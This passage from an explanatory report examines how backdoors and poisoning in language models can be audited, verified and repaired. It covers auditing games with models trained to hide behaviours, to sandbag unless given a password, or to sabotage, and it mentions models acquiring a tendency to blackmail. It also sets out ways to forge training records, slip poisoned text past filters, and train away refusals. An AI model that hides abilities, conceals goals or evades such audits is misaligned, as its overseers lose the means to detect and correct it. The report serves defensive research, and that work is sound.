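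Anthropic's follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gives better evidence. AI agents replayed the game with tools for chatting with the model, examining its internal activity and searching its training data by meaning. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The researchers report that both the interpretability tools and the data search were "key to winning". These success rates may be too optimistic because they developed the agents on the same game.

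The data in this game were also unusually revealing. Marks and colleagues had trained the model partly on documents that described the reward models' flaws in plain language, so a search could find something close to a written explanation, which a saboteur would have no reason to provide. In the subliminal learning experiments, a similar search would have found only lists of numbers.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI agents find hidden behaviours without the training data. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained it not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right.

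| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Another AI writes varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Another AI sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another AI writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by a separate auditing agent | 30.9% |
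| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tools didn't examine the model's internal activity. Tools that did raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confession. One problem was false leads. For example, the "honesty" tool often made models confess to faults they didn't have.

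Models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations, which is another reason to think the game by Marks and colleagues was easier than a real case. In the hardest group, which learned from examples and had the strongest training against confession, agents succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool added more than about two percentage points. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may use the tools better. They also released the training data, so somebody could repeat the experiment with data search as one of the tools and measure how much it adds. Somebody could do the same with Anthropic's first game, because Anthropic has published a replica of the model along with its training data.

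Auditors did worse when their opponents were also trying to provoke false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team produced five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This is like a backdoor in reverse, because the password turns the bad behaviour off. The other three models were harmless, but the team could give them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

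The auditors had the weights but did not know how their opponents had trained the models. After 160 hours, they had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly, while tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. Training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so the auditors couldn't treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging.

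A model that doesn't hide what it is doing is easier to audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The three models weren't trained to conceal their sabotage, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until someone supplies the trigger.

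These experiments show that auditors can sometimes find hidden behaviour without the training data, but not that they can rule it out. The experiment with Anthropic's agents suggests that access to the data improves their chances of finding it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that no efficient scanner can find every backdoor, at least in the simple networks it covers, if its cryptographic assumption holds. Khilar notes that this proof and later ones assume that the attacker constructs the weights, as a dishonest developer could.

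A stranger who plants text on web pages has much less control than a developer. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that a backdoor planted through poisoned data must have a trigger the model can learn to recognise from examples, and that someone with the weights could in principle reconstruct any such trigger. If this is right, better scanners might eventually catch most attacks by outsiders, but a skilled and dishonest developer could still evade them. Public training data would not reveal that developer's backdoor, because the developer in the 2022 proof can train on clean data.

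## Checking that the published data and code produced the weights

A dishonest developer doesn't need an undetectable backdoor if it can publish clean data and release weights trained on something else. Signing the weights wouldn't expose this, since a signature shows who released a file but not what went into it. Outsiders would need a way to confirm that the weights came from the published data and code and nothing else.

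### Why retraining doesn't settle it

Few organisations could afford to repeat a large model's training and compare the results. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government repeating every training run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

Money isn't the only obstacle. Retraining almost never gives the same weights, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. Double precision, a standard number format, keeps about 16 significant digits. Just above 10¹⁶ it can represent only even whole numbers, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶. The same three numbers can then give two different totals:

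(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Developers mostly train language models in coarser formats, where the problem appears with much smaller numbers. In BF16, a common format for weights, 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

Every training step involves a huge number of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most models, splits each sum among thousands of parallel lanes. Different chips split it differently, which can slightly change the result. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes determinism, which means getting the same result every time on one machine, from bitwise reproducibility, which means getting the same result, to the last bit, on different hardware. Most training software has a deterministic mode, but outsiders rarely have the developer's machines.

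A tiny difference in one step changes the starting weights for the next, and after tens of thousands of steps the two models' weights differ throughout. The reviewer can't tell whether rounding or undeclared data caused the difference. The new model would still be useful as the trusted anchor in a comparison like the one Haselhorst and colleagues developed, but that comparison can miss a backdoor.

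### Replaying short stretches of training

Rounding errors have little time to grow over a short stretch of training. Jia and colleagues used this fact in 2021 to design proof-of-learning. As *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes it, the developer saves checkpoints of the weights throughout training and records which data it used between checkpoints, signatures of those data, and the training settings. A verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and accepts the record if the result is close enough to the later one.

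*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies this method to a developer that secretly trains a model on private data before training it on the declared data. The developer's record would have to start from untrained weights, so the developer would need false entries to cover the private stage. The verifier could expose a false entry by repeating that part of the training with the declared data.

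Jia and colleagues meant the method to prove who owned a model, so checking a record had to take less computation than producing it, and forging one had to take more than honest training. Other researchers soon found ways to forge records with little computation. The attacks exploited the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the data, and the verifier's need to tolerate small differences. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn in *ReplayAudit* that a dishonest developer can build up a hidden change in small steps that each fall within the tolerance. Zingg and colleagues conclude that proof-of-learning isn't robust enough to rely on.

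In 2023 Choi and colleagues proposed a stricter method, proof-of-training-data, to block the known attacks. It derives the starting weights and data order from a hash of the dataset, so the developer can't choose either. Changing a single character in one document would change the order completely, so the developer can't swap documents afterwards and keep the same record.

The method also uses the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a document *d* and a checkpoint with weights *W*, the verifier calculates:

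memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average error on unseen text − error on *d*

This number jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document, then slowly falls. If a developer invented a checkpoint or spliced two training runs together, the jumps would be missing or the memory of earlier text would stop abruptly. The verifier can test 1% of the text in each stretch, which adds only about 1.3% to the computation used for training. Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter model and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, and the pattern was clearer in the larger models.

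A memory test can't detect undeclared data, though, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly mixed 5% computer code into the data for one stretch of training. The weights changed suspiciously fast during that stretch, and repeating it exposed the difference. But they say the method can't detect small additions and therefore can't yet "spot inserted backdoors". Souly and colleagues later planted backdoors that needed only very small additions.

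*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) presents Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method designed specifically to detect backdoors by checking every training step as it happens. The auditor starts from the same weights as the developer, freezes the earlier layers, and repeats the update only for the last ones, which seem especially sensitive to poisoned data. If the auditor's weights differ from the developer's by more than a set threshold, the auditor rejects the step. Each check takes about a third as long as the training step.

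The check is expensive, at a third of the cost of training, and the auditor must receive the whole model after every step. Seddik and colleagues also tested it only on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and only when at least 10% of the examples in a batch were poisoned. A single planted document as long as those Souly and colleagues used would make up only about 0.04% of the text in a typical training step of Donaghy and colleagues' OPEN-1B model. Its effect on the last layers might be too small to distinguish from rounding error.

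### Drawing the data order from a public source

The seed in proof-of-training-data depends partly on a number that the developer chooses, which lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. The number has about four billion possible values, and a developer could try many of them to find a convenient data order. Choi and colleagues argue that guessing is too slow to find a useful order, but a public source of randomness would remove the developer's choice.

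In the scheme Zingg and colleagues suggest, the developer would have to publish a hash of its dataset before the draw. The random number could come from a service such as drand, through which several organisations jointly publish a new random value at regular intervals. Nobody can predict the value, and anyone can look it up later.

A developer could cheat by publishing many hashes and keeping whichever one gave it a favourable order. To prevent this, it would have to commit publicly to one dataset and one future random value, and explain any restart. The scheme also doesn't show that the developer followed the order it drew, so somebody would still have to check the training.

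### Proofs that don't require a replay

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer would publish cryptographic fingerprints of its data and weights, along with a proof that the data produced the weights, which a verifier could check without seeing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which the proof fails, except with negligible probability, if the developer swaps in a forbidden example, skips an update or changes a setting.

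*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that its data produced its weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data or the weights and receive answers with proofs. A hospital could use a system like this to show that its model came from the records an auditor had inspected, without publishing any of them. Linking a dataset to a model therefore does not strictly require public data.

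The obstacle to proofs of training is the computing time they require. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that takes up to a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has about 67,000 times as many parameters, and a training run has at least tens of thousands of updates. The survey describes proofs of training as prototypes.

Some proofs with similar names require less computation but show much less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every update from proofs of some property of the finished model. The computation needed for the second kind doesn't grow with the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a "proof of training" of this second kind, which shows that a particular set of weights reaches a claimed score on given pieces of text. A backdoored model could actually reach that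 score if none of the text contained the trigger.

Attested training relies on hardware instead of mathematics. The developer trains the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that is meant to stop even the machine's owner from changing what runs there. The chip hashes the code and data as they load and signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature, hash the published files and compare the hashes. Rounding differences don't affect this check because nobody has to repeat the calculation.

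So far, researchers have shown this working only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because protected hardware is limited, according to Zingg and colleagues. Users would also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and believe that nobody had broken the protection. Someone who suspects a government of planting backdoors might reasonably worry that it could also pressure a chipmaker.

Liu and Sharma try to produce a similar record without special chips. Their software runs alongside training and writes a signed entry for every step, with hashes of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after. Each entry incorporates the previous one, so nobody can remove or rewrite an entry without breaking the chain. The software also immediately replays a random 1% of steps. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs took at most 19% longer with the software.

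In Liu and Sharma's tests, the software almost always detected substituted or added data when there was enough of it to poison a model and the changes were spread evenly over the run. It also works for open-weight models, since an outsider can ask whether a particular text was in the training data without receiving the rest. But the program that signs the entries runs on the developer's own computer, with its code disguised to make it hard to read, and they assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour. That may be good enough for their main purpose, checking claims in research papers, but a government with skilled programmers would be a much more determined opponent.

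### A model that anyone can replay

OPEN-1B, released in September 2026, is the most complete attempt so far to solve the problem for a public model. Donaghy and colleagues trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 training steps on ordinary hardware and should get the same weights to the last bit. The team has a commercial interest in the technique because their employer, Gensyn, wants to run a worldwide market in which anyone can rent out computers for training. *Verde* explains that Gensyn needs a way to check strangers' work in such a market.

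The team first had to make the arithmetic identical on every chip. RepOps, their library of mathematical operations, adds the terms of every long sum in one fixed order. A chip can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding or with two, so RepOps always uses two. Apple's GPUs treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero, so RepOps makes other chips do the same. It calculates each random number from only the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the random numbers are the same however many chips share the work.

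The chips must also read the same text in the same step. Ordinary software deals out training text differently when the number of GPUs changes. OPEN-1B's software instead defines a single stream of text before assigning any of it to a GPU:

1. It uses random numbers derived from the seed to choose which source supplies the next document, and to shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file.
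2. It joins the chosen documents together, with a marker after each, and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens.
3. It gives each training step a fixed range of windows. If there are *R* GPUs, the GPU with number *r* takes every window *m* for which *m* mod *R* = *r*.

Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU reads a window, but not what the window contains or when the model learns from it. This helped during the run, when the team had to restart training several times because of technical problems. They confirmed that each restart had worked by checking that the repeated steps gave the same hashes as before.

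At the end of each training step, every GPU calculates its share of the gradients, and the GPUs combine these in a fixed order. The software then hashes the data, the weights, the gradients and the training algorithm's running records. An auditor with one computer repeats the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, adds up the gradients in the same order, updates the weights and compares the hashes with the originals. The auditing software runs on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and on ordinary processors. The release also includes the full dataset, the training code and a checkpoint for every hundredth step.

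### What exact reproducibility cost

On the full cluster, OPEN-1B's software was about five times slower than optimized training software not built for reproducibility, even without counting the hashing, which added about six seconds to each step. With hashing, the team's figures imply that training was nearly seven times slower. The slowdown would have been worse if the team hadn't done much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

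OPEN-1B is also a weaker model than OLMo 2 1B, an Ai2 model of similar size. After pretraining, it averaged 25.4% on ten benchmarks, against 31.9% for OLMo. Ai2 trained OLMo on 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as were used for OPEN-1B, and Donaghy and colleagues say their software was too slow to match this. Training with 8-bit numbers probably made the model worse too. By the end of training, the same design trained in BF16 predicted text better by about 0.2 nats per token, so OPEN-1B typically gave the correct next token about 18% less probability than the BF16 version did.

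A fivefold increase in cost would be hard to accept for a large model. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes a recent Marin release with 67 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, 25 times as many as OPEN-1B. Marin published everything needed to repeat the training, but not in a form that would let outsiders reproduce the weights exactly.

Much of the slowdown might be avoidable if the auditor could use the same hardware as the developer. Xia and colleagues made fine-tuning deterministic on one type of GPU. For a model with 7 billion parameters, determinism and record-keeping together added 13% to 50% to the training time, depending on the length of the text. Their auditing software then reproduced 2,100 steps across several models, bit for bit. Fine-tuning on one GPU is easier to control than pretraining on a cluster, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still,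 an official auditor with the right chips could probably keep the slowdown well below fivefold, while members of the public with different kinds of hardware would need something like RepOps.

OPEN-1B's guarantee covers only pretraining. A developer that turned the model into an assistant could plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, so auditors would need the same kind of record for that stage. Reinforcement learning would be harder to cover, because the model generates its own training text and auditors would have to be able to reproduce that text too.

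Donaghy and colleagues also call RepOps "proprietary". If auditors can't read and rebuild the library themselves, they have to trust a checking tool supplied by the company that trained the model. As with Ken Thompson's compiler, matching hashes would mean little if every auditor ran the same rigged program. Someone could remove this doubt by writing an independent version that follows the same rules and produces the same hashes.

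### How many steps to check

At the speed the team measured on a machine with eight H100s, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and 2.4 years to repeat the whole run. The team therefore wants many volunteers to check a few steps each.

If an auditor checks a random share *p* of the steps, and the developer altered *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is approximately:

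1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose an auditor checks 3% of OPEN-1B's steps, or about 2,430. If the developer altered only one step, the auditor has a 3% chance of finding it. If the developer altered 100, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to show that the record is false.

| Altered steps | Checking 1% | Checking 3% | Checking 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
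| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | more than 99.9% |
| 250 | 92% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

The bottom row roughly describes a developer who hid 250 undeclared documents at random throughout the run, since most of them would fall in different steps. In that case, a small audit would very likely expose the deception.

A developer who cheated carefully, though, would alter as few steps as possible. It could even replace the weights with others prepared elsewhere, instead of altering a training step. Every later step would be genuine and would replay perfectly. A large replacement would cause a visible jump in the weights, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect small edits, which might be enough for a backdoor. A 3% audit offers little protection against this, so the volunteers would have to check every step.

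This is feasible for a model as small as OPEN-1B. Replaying all 80,957 steps would take about 21,000 hours on one H100 and cost roughly $63,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. A thousand volunteers with equally fast chips could finish in a day. They would need to coordinate, because if each picked 81 steps at random, about 37% of the steps would go unchecked. Others would also have to repeat some of the work, since a volunteer could falsely report that a step had passed. A false report that a step failed is less of a problem because anyone can replay that step.

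Checking random steps is inefficient because an auditor has to start each replay from a checkpoint. OPEN-1B's checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so checking one random step means replaying about 50 steps on average. Checking whole stretches between checkpoints makes more sense. Checking 24 of the roughly 810 stretches would still cover about 3% of the run, and would be about as likely as before to expose 100 altered steps scattered across it. If all 100 were in the same stretch, the chance would fall to 3%.

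Xia and colleagues tried to improve on choosing steps at random. Their system is for a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to confirm that the company did the work as agreed. The company first seals its records, and a random number published afterwards determines which steps the auditor checks, so it can't know in advance which steps are safe to alter. The auditor checks more of the steps where the company's records show unusual changes in the model's error or weights. In their working version, the random number came from the auditor's computer instead of a public service.

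Focusing on unusual steps helped only with some kinds of cheating. When the researchers altered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, this method cut the time for an equally effective audit by 49% in one test and 67% in another. When they skipped updates instead, the affected steps looked normal, and the audit took 38% longer than one that chose steps purely at random. The researchers also used their knowledge of which steps were false to decide how many to check, which a real auditor couldn't do. Poisoned text that looks ordinary might not stand out in such records either, so an auditor should still check plenty of steps at random.

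### What a successful check would prove

If volunteers replayed every step of OPEN-1B with software they trusted, they would know that the declared data and code produced the weights, and that nobody had added undeclared documents, switched datasets or edited the weights during pretraining. This would rule out the tampering that is hardest to detect by reading published data, including much of what a dishonest developer or insider could do.

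Such a check wouldn't show that the data were harmless. Two-thirds of OPEN-1B's training mix came from DCLM-baseline, the public collection in which Xu, Liu and colleagues found many benchmark questions. Donaghy and colleagues relied on the filters that the creators of their four sources had applied, and added only a few simple ones. If an outsider had planted 250 poisoned pages in one of those sources, OPEN-1B would have learned from them in the declared order, and every hash would still match.

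Donaghy and colleagues overstate what an audit can show when they write that it lets people be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in the model. Auditors could be certain which text the model had learned from, but the experiments with owls and bird names show that people can't always predict what a model will learn from a text. A replay also wouldn't expose the backdoor in Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 proof, which depends on rigged random numbers, though OPEN-1B's seed of 42 leaves little room for rigging.

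A full replay would make other checks more valuable. Someone who searches the published data for OLMo or Apertus has to trust the developer's claim that the model learned from those documents and no others. With OPEN-1B, a reviewer could confirm that claim, so any poison from pretraining would have to be in the published text.

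## Who gains from publication, and what it costs

Attackers can read published data and code too. They can't change the data a finished model was trained on, so publication mainly helps someone who wants to poison a later model built from the same sources with the same filters.

### What a poisoner can learn

An attacker can use a published list of sources to see which websites are worth targeting. The list reveals little about the biggest sources, because most developers are known to collect Wikipedia and Common Crawl, but it is more useful for finding small specialist sites, where fewer people would notice an odd page.

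The filters are more useful to an attacker. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that attackers who know how a filter works can write poisoned text that gets past it. With the filter's code, an attacker can test drafts privately, as often as necessary. In Banerjee and Aarne's example, an attacker had to plant about 250,000 documents to get 250 past the filter, but an attacker who could run the filter first would need to plant only the 250 that pass.

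A developer could limit this by adding a new, secret filter for each model and publishing it after training. Users would still get the full pipeline for every model they run, and attackers would always face at least one filter they couldn't test in advance. But this takes extra work, and open developers often reuse filters that are already public, as Donaghy and colleagues did for OPEN-1B.

Public data can also help attackers jailbreak models. Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages that are rare in their training data, and an attacker could search the data to find them. But an attacker could also find languages that work by trying a few dozen, so publication saves only some effort.

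Publishing a model's weights helps attackers much more than publishing its training data and code. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply train away the model's refusals, and jailbreaks developed on one model sometimes work on others. A developer of an open-weight model has already accepted that risk. Nobody seems to have measured how much releasing the data and code adds to it, and Zingg and colleagues call for research on this.

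### What defenders can learn

Defenders can also test a public filter. Researchers could add harmless marked documents to the raw text, count how many get through, and propose a better filter. A developer that keeps its filter secret gets this help only from people it chooses. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that unknown backdoors are harder to detect when the training data are secret, because no substitute dataset, however large, covers everything a model might have learned.

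Some useful checks need only the model's files, though. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* describes a scan that found a privacy flaw in over 200 Hugging Face models without needing their training data. When a server handled several users' requests together, information could leak from one request to another. The flaw was an accidental result of how the models compress numbers.

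Zingg and colleagues think that openness currently favours attackers, largely because developers can't easily repair or recall a released model. That is a good reason to worry about publishing weights, but a weaker reason to keep filters secret, because a filter is ordinary code that a developer can fix before the next training run.

### Lists that change after review

A developer who publishes web addresses instead of text gives attackers another opening. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that this danger was practical for large image datasets. Some of the listed domains had expired, so a stranger could have bought them and changed what later users downloaded. The researchers warned the maintainers and recommended publishing a hash of each item, and several datasets have since added hashes.

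Hashes can show that a page has changed but can't restore the original, so a fixed copy of the full text, with hashes, is even better. But many developers publish web addresses instead of copies because they have no right to distribute the text.

### Repair by retraining

Once somebody has found a backdoor, the most reliable repair is to remove the poisoned data and retrain the model. How much training the developer has to repeat depends on where the poisoned data was. If it was in the fine-tuning examples, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages.

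Poison in the pretraining data is much more expensive to remove. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass over OLMo-2-32B's 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²³ operations. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need roughly 600,000 hours, which would cost nearly $2 million at $3 an hour, before any post-training. Published checkpoints would hardly reduce the cost, because if 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random, the first would appear on average after only 0.4% of the run, and retraining would have to start before that point.

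The cleaning may not have to be perfect. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor, so removing most of 250 might be enough. Traits that pass from one model to another are harder to remove. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe work by Conmy in which models picked up political censorship and a tendency to blackmail from other models' answers, even after researchers removed the answers that obviously showed these traits. A developer with this problem might have to replace all the text that the faulty model wrote.

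A developer can retrain its own model without publishing anything, so publication matters for repair when the developer has closed down, refuses to help or planted the backdoor itself. In the last case, retraining has an advantage over every other repair. If the developer published clean data but hid a backdoor in the weights, outsiders who retrained from the published files would get a backdoor-free model without having to find the trigger first.

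### Repair without the data

Removing a backdoor from finished weights takes far less computing, and researchers published many ways to do it in 2026. Several require knowing the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes one for models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. The repairer gives a frozen copy of the poisoned model prompts without the trigger, which it answers normally, and trains a second copy to make the same predictions when the trigger is added. This method needs neither a clean model nor a set of correct answers.

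Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, edit the weights directly. They compare the model's average internal activity with and without the trigger, which gives a direction, *b*, that the backdoor depends on. The obvious edit is to stop each layer from adding anything in that direction. But *b* overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests, so this edit also made the model more willing to do harm. Their solution is to change the weights, *W*, of each edited layer like this:

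*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖²

Here *u* is the part of *b* at right angles to four refusal directions. Multiplying *W*′ by *b*ᵀ gives zero, so the layer no longer adds anything along *b*. Its output along the refusal directions stays the same. Further small corrections keep edits in early layers from disturbing refusals in later ones. Across several model families, the method left fewer working backdoors on average than the other methods in the study, and none of the attacks that insert malicious code succeeded afterwards.

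Someone repairing a model often won't know the trigger, because no existing detection method reliably exposes hidden backdoors. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reached this conclusion after benchmarking such methods. Removing a known backdoor can sometimes remove an unknown one too. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models of up to 8 billion parameters with up to eight backdoors each, including one that switched the text to French and another that made it all capitals. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested whether the others still worked.

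In Llama 3.1 8B, training against the German trigger also disabled the French one. Training on clean text alone did not disable any of the backdoors. Two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived unless the researchers targeted them directly. Each repair used about 84 million tokens. By the same arithmetic as before, that much training would cost around $35 in computing for a model the size of OLMo-2-32B. But every trigger consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern, and an attacker's trigger might look quite different.

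Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, used the same idea to repair models. They planted a second backdoor with a trigger they chose, then removed it with further training. The hidden backdoors in their main tests made models comply with harmful requests. The table shows how many of 99 such requests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not refuse when the hidden trigger was present.

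| Repair | Trigger is a random string | Trigger is a Shakespearean style | Trigger is a sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| CROW, which trains for steadier internal activity | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR, which trains against simulated triggers | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Planting and removing a dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

The dummy backdoor also did little damage to this model. BEEAR nearly matched it on the random string but lowered the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy method's main weakness is that the defender must guess what the hidden backdoor does. A dummy that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies for different aims. They have not yet tested the method against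 an attacker who expects it.

Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, an article on a Russian security news site, summarises three more methods. One edits the small set of weights that LoRA fine-tuning adds, which cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to under 10%. Another steers any backdoor into a separate component during fine-tuning, so that the developer can switch the component off afterwards. In most tests on four model families, this second method cut the success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%, but it can't help someone who downloads a model that is already poisoned.

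The remaining method requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model, and most users would have neither. The repairer plants different backdoors in copies of the suspect model, suppresses the components that all these backdoors change, and restores the model's abilities with some ordinary training. However, Kim and colleagues say that methods that work without the trigger vary in success across models and attacks.

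A general off switch for backdoors would be simpler still. Harabor, Ye and colleagues looked for one in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), using 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They tried steering each model's internal activity in a direction taken from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents, but this worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally have the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

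Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues had more success with steering, making about 80% of backdoored responses safe in two models at once. The two results don't conflict, because this team first located the layers that drove the backdoor, and repair works well when the people doing it already know a good deal about the backdoor.

A low attack success rate after a repair also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If backdoor repairs work the same way, later fine-tuning could bring the behaviour back. Retraining on clean data avoids this, which is the strongest practical reason to want the training data after someone finds a backdoor.

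However, retraining from the original data isn't always relevant. Harabor and colleagues note that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face are labelled "abliterated", meaning somebody, usually an individual, has removed their ability to refuse requests. If that person also added a backdoor, the simplest repair is to repeat the abliteration on the developer's release.

### Copyright, privacy and licences

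Publication makes legal claims easier to prove. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on their book usually needs a court order to find out. If the data are public, the author can search for the book in seconds. Zingg and colleagues expect this to lead to lawsuits. They say that users could also lose access to a model or face claims themselves, and that governments and other prominent users may attract the most scrutiny.

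Keeping training data secret does not fully protect developers from lawsuits. Anthropic never published its training data, but in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors over pirated books. A developer that has broken the law also has no good claim to be protected from evidence of it. The legal risk of publishing is harder to justify for developers who acted in good faith while the law was unsettled.

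Privacy is a more serious objection, because publication harms people who didn't choose it. Web pages contain names, addresses and other personal details. Software can delete many of these, but it misses some and also removes harmless text. Researchers can extract pieces of training data even from closed models, so keeping a dataset private doesn't fully protect the people in it. But publication exposes the whole dataset at once, and a developer that later deletes a person's details can't delete them from other people's copies.

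Some protections apply only to the model. With the "goldfish" method, for example, the developer leaves some tokens out of the training calculation so that the model is less likely to repeat passages word for word, but anyone could still read those passages in the published dataset.

A developer that wants to publish everything also has to do without data that it can't redistribute. Zingg and colleagues cite studies in which high-quality private data improved models, and the owners of such data rarely want to release it publicly. NVIDIA and the developers of Soofi S publish only the data that licences allow. This avoids weakening the model, but the public can't check the unpublished text for poison. Zingg and colleagues don't estimate how much private data improves a model, so it is hard to say how much quality a developer loses by doing without it.

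They also report that legal uncertainty has led developers to publish less training data. Some collections have disappeared, including the books in RedPajama, an early public dataset. The legal risk clearly deters some developers, but part of the evidence for this decline dates from January 2025, and others have since published several complete datasets, including those for SwaFlow and Apertus 1.5.

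Competitors also gain from publication, because they can use the data without paying to collect and clean it. A company may count this as a loss, but for a public project like Apertus it is more like a goal, since other countries and small research groups can build on the work.

### Dangerous knowledge

According to Zingg and colleagues, filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that remain robust after a developer publishes the weights. A criminal can train away a model's refusals, but this doesn't give the model knowledge it never had. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that making a model forget the knowledge after training is a poor substitute for filtering.

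Filtering harmful documents out of training data conflicts with full openness, because reviewers would like to see the raw text and the filter as well as the filtered text. Publishing the removed documents would give a criminal a ready-made collection to train the model on, which would undo the filtering. Publishing only the filter would still help the criminal, who could run it on Common Crawl and keep whatever it rejected. Even publishing a hash of each removed document would be risky, because a criminal could hash every page in a public archive and look for matches.

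A developer could instead publish a single hash of all the removed documents, which wouldn't identify any one of them, and let approved auditors check the collection against it. The public could then no longer rerun the filter and spot documents that an insider added afterwards. But they could still search everything the model learned from. Withholding the removed documents would hardly weaken a search for poisoned data, because a model can't learn a backdoor from documents removed before training.

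### If only auditors see the data

A confidential audit avoids or nearly avoids several of these drawbacks. Attackers don't get the filters, criminals don't get the removed documents, and competitors don't get the dataset. Personal details reach only a few more people. A developer can keep its licensed data if the licence allows an inspection, and data owners are much more likely to accept an inspection than publication.

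Keeping the training data private only partly reduces copyright risk. Authors can't search the data whenever they like, but a court can still order a search, as happened to OpenAI. Keeping the data private also doesn't change the risks from published weights.

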